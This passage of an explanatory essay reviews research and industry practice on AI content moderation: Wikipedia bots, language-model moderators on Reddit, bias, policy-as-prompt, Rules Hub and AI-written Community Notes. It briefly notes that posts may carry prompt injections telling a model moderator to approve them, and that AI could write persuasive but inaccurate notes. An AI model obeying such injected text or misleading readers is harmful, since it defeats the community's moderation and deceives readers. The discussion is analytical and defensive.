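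*ModSandbox* (2022) proposes showing moderators the mistakes a pattern is likely to make before they switch it on. Otherwise, they learn about a mistake only when a harmless post disappears or a bad one gets through.

### Wikipedia's bot and the newcomers it helped to turn away

On Wikipedia, the bot ClueBot NG scores new edits and undoes those that look like vandalism. It went offline four times in 2011. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that edits took almost twice as long to be undone during these outages, but people and other tools eventually dealt with the bad edits that the bot would have caught.

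The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. Readers saw less vandalism while it was running, and volunteers had less to undo. Wikipedia coped without it because enough people still knew how to do the work. A community that had left moderation to software for years might not have enough people who did.

But quick rejection can discourage people who mean well. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker and colleagues (2013) investigated why Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007. They judged the quality of newcomers' early edits and checked what happened to them. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) summarises their finding that the share of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but that other editors and bots were undoing more of their first-session work. Newcomers whose work was rejected in this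 way were less likely to stay.

Bots were only partly responsible, because volunteers also used programs such as Huggle, which let a person reject an edit with very little effort. Wikipedia's standards were rising at the same time, and the study couldn't randomly assign which edits were rejected, so it can't show how many editors left because of the software.

A small error rate can still affect many newcomers. If a filter wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable posts and each newcomer makes three posts in the first week, about 14% of well-behaved newcomers would have at least one post rejected. A regular member might complain and carry on, but someone with no attachment to the community may leave.

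### The first language-model moderators

Language models seemed able to judge the meaning of comments, whereas AutoModerator could only match patterns. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave a model the rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to moderate comments. In the median subreddit, 64% of its decisions were correct, and 83% of the comments it flagged broke a rule.

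*LLM-Mod* (Kolla and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke a rule. It did best on violations identifiable by particular words, which AutoModerator could already handle.

On a forum where one post in ten broke the rules, most of the posts that such a model flagged would have broken no rules. Models have improved greatly since then, but newer tests suggest that some of the difficulty comes from what the model is told.

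### Newer tests on communities' own decisions

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared several moderation models on 97 subreddits, using 100 examples from each. Models given the subreddit a comment came from did better than those without it. But ChatGPT did no better with a subreddit's full written rules than with only its name. The study concludes that the written rules often don't show how moderators apply the more specific ones.

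Past decisions seem to be more informative. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on earlier moderation decisions from 15 subreddits. On average, the small models were 11.5% more accurate than larger general-purpose models without this training.

*MoMoE* (2025) tried to extend this approach to communities without a model of their own. It combined models trained on particular subreddits, or on particular kinds of violation, and tested them on 30 other subreddits. The versions trained on subreddits scored 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Those trained on kinds of violation scored 0.67 but performed more consistently across communities. A model trained on past decisions also copies the past moderators' mistakes, and these tests would count a copied mistake as correct.

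*The Gray Area* tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received a comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on approvals and removals. The cases were split equally between the two, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

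| Type of case | Score of the best model, Llama 70B |
|---|---|
| Only people acted, and they agreed | 0.61 |
| A person reversed a bot | 0.59 |
| People disagreed with each other | about 0.51 |
| A bot was involved, and nobody disagreed | about 0.51 |

The model did little better than guessing when human moderators disagreed with each other, and only somewhat better when they agreed. Its agreement with moderators also varied between communities and was slightly higher for experienced moderators than for inexperienced ones.

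These scores probably understate what a current model could do with better information. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, the two commercial models in the test, are smaller versions built for low cost. None of the six models saw the surrounding conversation or the commenter's history, which moderators often check. Nearly 40% of the comments in the full logs were included because moderators had reviewed an entire thread. If moderators removed a harmless comment along with the rest of its thread, no model could have identified the reason from the comment's wording.

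Communities remove posts for breaking rules more often than they record what they appreciate. *VASTU* (2026) reports that language models struggle to recognise online communities' values, so a model that reliably spots insults may still misjudge which contributions a community values.

### Consistency and bias

A model that judges the same post consistently may still disagree with another model. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez and colleagues, 2024) found that models with similar overall accuracy could make opposite decisions about the same content. A community that switched to an equally accurate model could therefore start removing different people's posts, even if its rules stayed the same.

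Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often relied on words for group identities to detect hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, and they missed hate expressed in coded language.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Those classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so the figure may no longer apply, but communities should still test AI moderators for dialect bias.

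Most of the evidence about non-native writers concerns AI-writing detectors, which have wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. An AI moderator enforcing a ban on AI-generated posts could make the same mistake, even if it treats non-native writers fairly under every other rule.

An average can hide such a bias. Suppose an AI moderator wrongly removes 4% of most members' acceptable posts but 12% of those in a dialect that one member in twenty uses. If everyone posts equally often, the overall rate is 4.4%, close to the rate for most members. Moderators would have to check a sample of posts in that dialect separately to notice that its speakers' acceptable posts are removed three times as often.

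### From a written rule to a model's instructions

Most of these systems use "policy-as-prompt". The software puts the community's rules into a prompt, perhaps with definitions and examples, then adds the post and asks the model to choose from a fixed set of decisions. Moderators can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. It takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

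But the community's rules are only part of the model's instructions. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, explain that models give priority to their provider's instructions, then to those of the companies and people who build on the model. If a community's rule conflicts with either of these, the model may not apply it. The post can also contain a prompt injection, an instruction to the model to approve it.

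Even without conflicts, a short rule can leave a lot undecided. Suppose a photography forum has the rule "No self-promotion" and an AI moderator reads these three posts:

| Post | What the rule alone suggests | What a moderator would also know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for software to find duplicate photos. A regular member recommends a free program and says she wrote it. | Remove it | Members may suggest their own free tools when someone asks, provided they say so. |
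| A member shares a landscape with his studio's name in the corner. | Unclear | Moderators decided two years ago to allow names but not web addresses. |
| A newcomer praises a paid editing app and says he has no connection to it. | Keep it | The account has praised the same app in five other forums this week. |

The decisions on the first two posts depend on local precedent. Moderators could add both decisions to the prompt so the model could apply them to similar posts. Another photography forum might have decided the opposite, so it couldn't safely copy the prompt.

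Judging the third post requires evidence about the account. A more detailed rule would not help a model that is given only the post, because the newcomer writes that he isn't promoting anything. The software would have to supply his posting history or pass the case to a person.

The example also suggests why adding the written rules didn't help ChatGPT in *Decoding the Rule Book*. A model can guess that a photography forum dislikes advertising, but it can't guess the decision about studio names, which the written rule doesn't mention.

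Teams also have to keep precedents up to date. When a moderator overturns the model's decision, the team has to determine whether the model made a mistake or the moderator created a new exception. If the team only restores the post, the model will remove the next one like it.

### Reddit's Rules Hub and its enforcement figures

Reddit is using Rules Hub to move moderation from pattern matching to AI prompts. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub, Safety Filters and a successor to Post Guidance will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. AutoModerator's other functions will stay, and Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

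Moderators choose which rules Rules Hub enforces. Social Media Today explains that they also choose whether each rule sends a suspect post to the moderation queue, filters it or removes it. Android Authority adds that moderators can try a rule on old posts first and read logs of why the system acted. Reddit says the system isn't ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

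A newsletter from the design company Zurb quotes a moderator who said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is one moderator's experience rather than a test, but the newsletter also reports that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. Digg also planned to use AI for community moderation, according to CJR's *The New Digg's Plan to Use AI for Community Moderation* (2025), but closed its open beta after two months.

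Separately, Reddit uses language models to enforce its sitewide rules, and it published results in July 2026. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) gives the company's figures:

- Users saw 20% less spam from January to March 2026 than in the previous three months.
- Reddit cancelled nearly two million inauthentic votes a day.
- The time from detecting hateful or violent content to acting on it fell below five seconds.
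- Users' exposure to harmful content fell by more than 40%.

Reddit's use of AI against marketing slop partly targets a new kind of spam, in which brands post disguised advertisements so that AI chatbots will mention them (Deccan Chronicle, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026).

The figures don't include how many innocent posts or votes the systems removed, how many people appealed, or how many appeals succeeded. A system that deleted twice as many innocent posts could show the same improvements. The figures also omit how much spam the systems missed. If Reddit can count only the spam it recognises, better-disguised spam would make exposure to spam appear to fall.

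The five seconds start when Reddit detects a post, which could be long after someone wrote it. The hate and violence system covered only English text at the time, so the result doesn't apply to communities in other languages. The 20% fall is relative to the last three months of 2025, which included the Christmas shopping season, when advertisers have more reason to post spam.

These are still useful signs that automation can act quickly at a scale volunteers couldn't match. To judge whether it acts correctly, outsiders would need people from the affected communities to check a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

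### AI-written Community Notes

Since July 2025, X, formerly Twitter, has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes for Community Notes, its programme for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers also propose notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI-written notes have to meet the same standard, and only people can rate them, so people still decide which notes appear.

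X's published method estimates each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If raters with a viewpoint of +1 like a note and those with a viewpoint of −1 don't, a slant of +1 explains the ratings, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both groups like the note, because slant can't explain their agreement. X generally shows a note once its score reaches about 0.4.

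This protects readers from a note that appeals to only one side, whoever wrote it. But people on both sides can like a note that is wrong, particularly if it is well written and they don't check its sources. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal for combining AI writers with human raters, warns that AI could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes.

Human attention also limits the system. If AI triples the number of proposed notes but people submit the same number of ratings, each note gets a third as many on average. Good notes could then take longer to appear, and most readers may have seen the misleading post by then.

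An AI's mistakes are less serious in Community Notes than in a removal queue. If a bad note is published, it adds a misleading comment to someone's post, but the post stays up and readers can judge both. If an AI moderator wrongly removes a post, other members may never know that anything was removed.

### WhatsApp administrators who wrote rules with AI

AI can also help write the rules. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't see most of what people post in groups, and administrators have to manage the groups with few tools. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 administrators in India to draft rules for their groups with Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp. The administrators then reacted to mock-ups of features that would detect violations, send warnings and suggest new rules.

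Most began with a short request that mentioned only the group's purpose. Meta AI typically returned 12 to 15 formal rules, many of them generic, such as a rule to be respectful. Some suggestions were still useful. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, which can affect eyesight, liked a rule about keeping audio messages short and clear. Members often used audio, but nobody had thought to write a rule about it.

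The chatbot also missed rules that groups had learned from experience. One administrator had banned sexual content after an incident, but the draft omitted that ban. Another changed a complete ban on business promotion to allow businesses from within the neighbourhood. The photography forum needed the same kind of local exception. The chatbot couldn't have accounted for the neighbourhood exception without information from the administrator.

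Written rules could seem absurd in groups of friends and relatives. Meta AI suggested a rule that one family's members "support each other through thick and thin", and the administrator deleted it because relatives didn't need one. Another administrator expected his friends to mock him for posting any rules.

Opinions on enforcement depended on how well people knew each other. Administrators of small groups wanted to speak to friends themselves. Some running large groups were happy for AI to send warnings. One of them, a woman whose group was mostly male students, feared harassment if she confronted members about sexual jokes. A few others wanted AI to act as the "bad cop" with an elderly relative or a close friend.

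Many administrators thought they had no right to let AI read their group's messages without members' consent. Some would share only the group's name and description, which they thought was enough for drafting rules. Several wanted to discuss suggested rules with other administrators or members before adopting them.

None of the administrators used the enforcement features on real messages, so the study shows only what they said they wanted. Nayak and colleagues recruited partly through acquaintances, and all the participants were aged 20 to 40 with at least some college education. Meta AI ran on Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably draft better rules. It would still have no information about a group's past incidents unless someone described them.

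### Whether AI moderation weakens communities

Neumann and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the main problem with policy-as-prompt. They see moderation as one of the ways a community governs itself. Moderators argue over difficult cases, members appeal, and this changes how the community understands its rules. If a model settles each case by itself, these arguments may never happen.

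Neumann and colleagues describe several ways in which a self-governing community could lose control when it uses an AI model to moderate. Its moderators might keep the model's prompt secret so that people can't exploit it, but then members couldn't see the rule the model actually applies. Moderators who stop judging cases could lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. They might also reword rules to suit the model, so that the community's standards start to depend on what the software can handle. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist people's decisions or add to their discussions.

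This argument concerns risks and doesn't measure what happened in communities that adopted AI moderators. Some of the risks also exist without AI. Reddit's moderators keep many AutoModerator patterns private, and members of r/ChangeMyView were poor at predicting human moderators' decisions.

The opposing argument is that software takes over repetitive work and leaves volunteers more time for judgement. *The Effects of Machine-powered Content Moderation* (2022) supports this with data from 156 subreddits. Moderators who delegated work to bots went on to do 20.2% more to correct members' behaviour and 14.9% more to support members. They seem to have spent their time differently rather than withdrawn.

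That evidence is also limited because the subreddits chose whether to use bots. Growth might have led a community both to adopt a bot and to need more human moderation. Bots in that period also mostly enforced simple patterns. A language model takes over some of the judgement, so volunteers may respond differently.

Both arguments can be right about different cases. A community loses little discussion when software removes the hundredth copy of a cryptocurrency advertisement, but it loses more when software decides whether "I'm a real woman" is a statement of identity or an insult. The community could have software send cases like the second to two moderators, and publish their decisions as precedents. Nayak and colleagues describe an existing tool that does part of this by finding controversial Reddit cases for several moderators to review.

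To keep their skills, moderators could also judge a random sample of ordinary cases before seeing the model's answer. If they disagree with the model more often than they used to, either the model or the community has changed.

### Advising, acting with an appeal, and acting alone

**Advising** leaves the decision to a human moderator. An AI moderator might summarise a long argument, find earlier decisions or flag a post for review. This use has the widest support in the evidence, because people can add the context that models lacked in the tests. Most of the Mastodon operators also said they wanted AI used this way.

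Moderators may stop checking an AI's recommendations. The Next Web cites Wharton researchers who found that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. If an AI made 1,000 recommendations and 100 were wrong, a moderator who accepted 80% of the recommendations regardless of quality would let about 80 mistakes through. The moderator is responsible for each decision, but the tool's supplier should have to show how often its recommendations are wrong.

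A moderator who looks only at flagged posts will also never see the violations the AI missed. Reading a few unflagged posts each week would reveal some of them.

**Letting an AI system act, with an appeal to a person,** suits clear violations where a quick response matters and people can reverse mistakes. ClueBot NG works this way, because its edits are public and any editor can undo them. ClueBot NG's outages are good evidence that it helps. AutoModerator's record also supports this arrangement, but only where moderators have time to review what it removes.

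An appeals process isn't enough if the people who most need it don't use it. Well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia could have argued for their edits, but many left instead. Moderators could review a sample of newcomers' removed posts even when nobody complains. If they restore 30 out of 100, the filter is too strict, even if few people appeal.

Communities can also limit when the software may act. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues tested an arrangement in which people write rules for when to trust a model, and the model acts only in those situations. A photography forum might let its AI moderator remove advertisements from accounts less than a day old but send everything else to a person. The moderators who set those limits would be responsible for them and for hearing appeals.

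Software is **acting alone** when nobody reviews its decision and the affected person has no dependable way to reach someone who can change it. Reddit's enforcement figures show that software can act very quickly, but they don't include error rates, so they don't show that it can safely act without review. The tests on disputed cases are a strong reason not to let it act alone on harassment, trolling or anything else that depends on intent.

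Automatic removal is easiest to justify for material that does serious harm while it waits for a moderator. One Mastodon operator has already accepted some wrongful deletions in order to remove suspected child sexual abuse images at once. The site can still have a person review any account ban that follows, because the image is already gone and the delay harms no one else.

A community can end up with this arrangement without choosing it. If moderators set Rules Hub to remove posts and then stop reading its logs, the AI is acting alone, although people could still overrule it. Members would reasonably blame the moderators who switched it on. But those moderators didn't choose the model and can't inspect it, so Reddit should answer for errors caused by the model or an update to it. Logging the model's version and the exact rule it received would help establish whether the moderators or Reddit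 need to fix a mistake.
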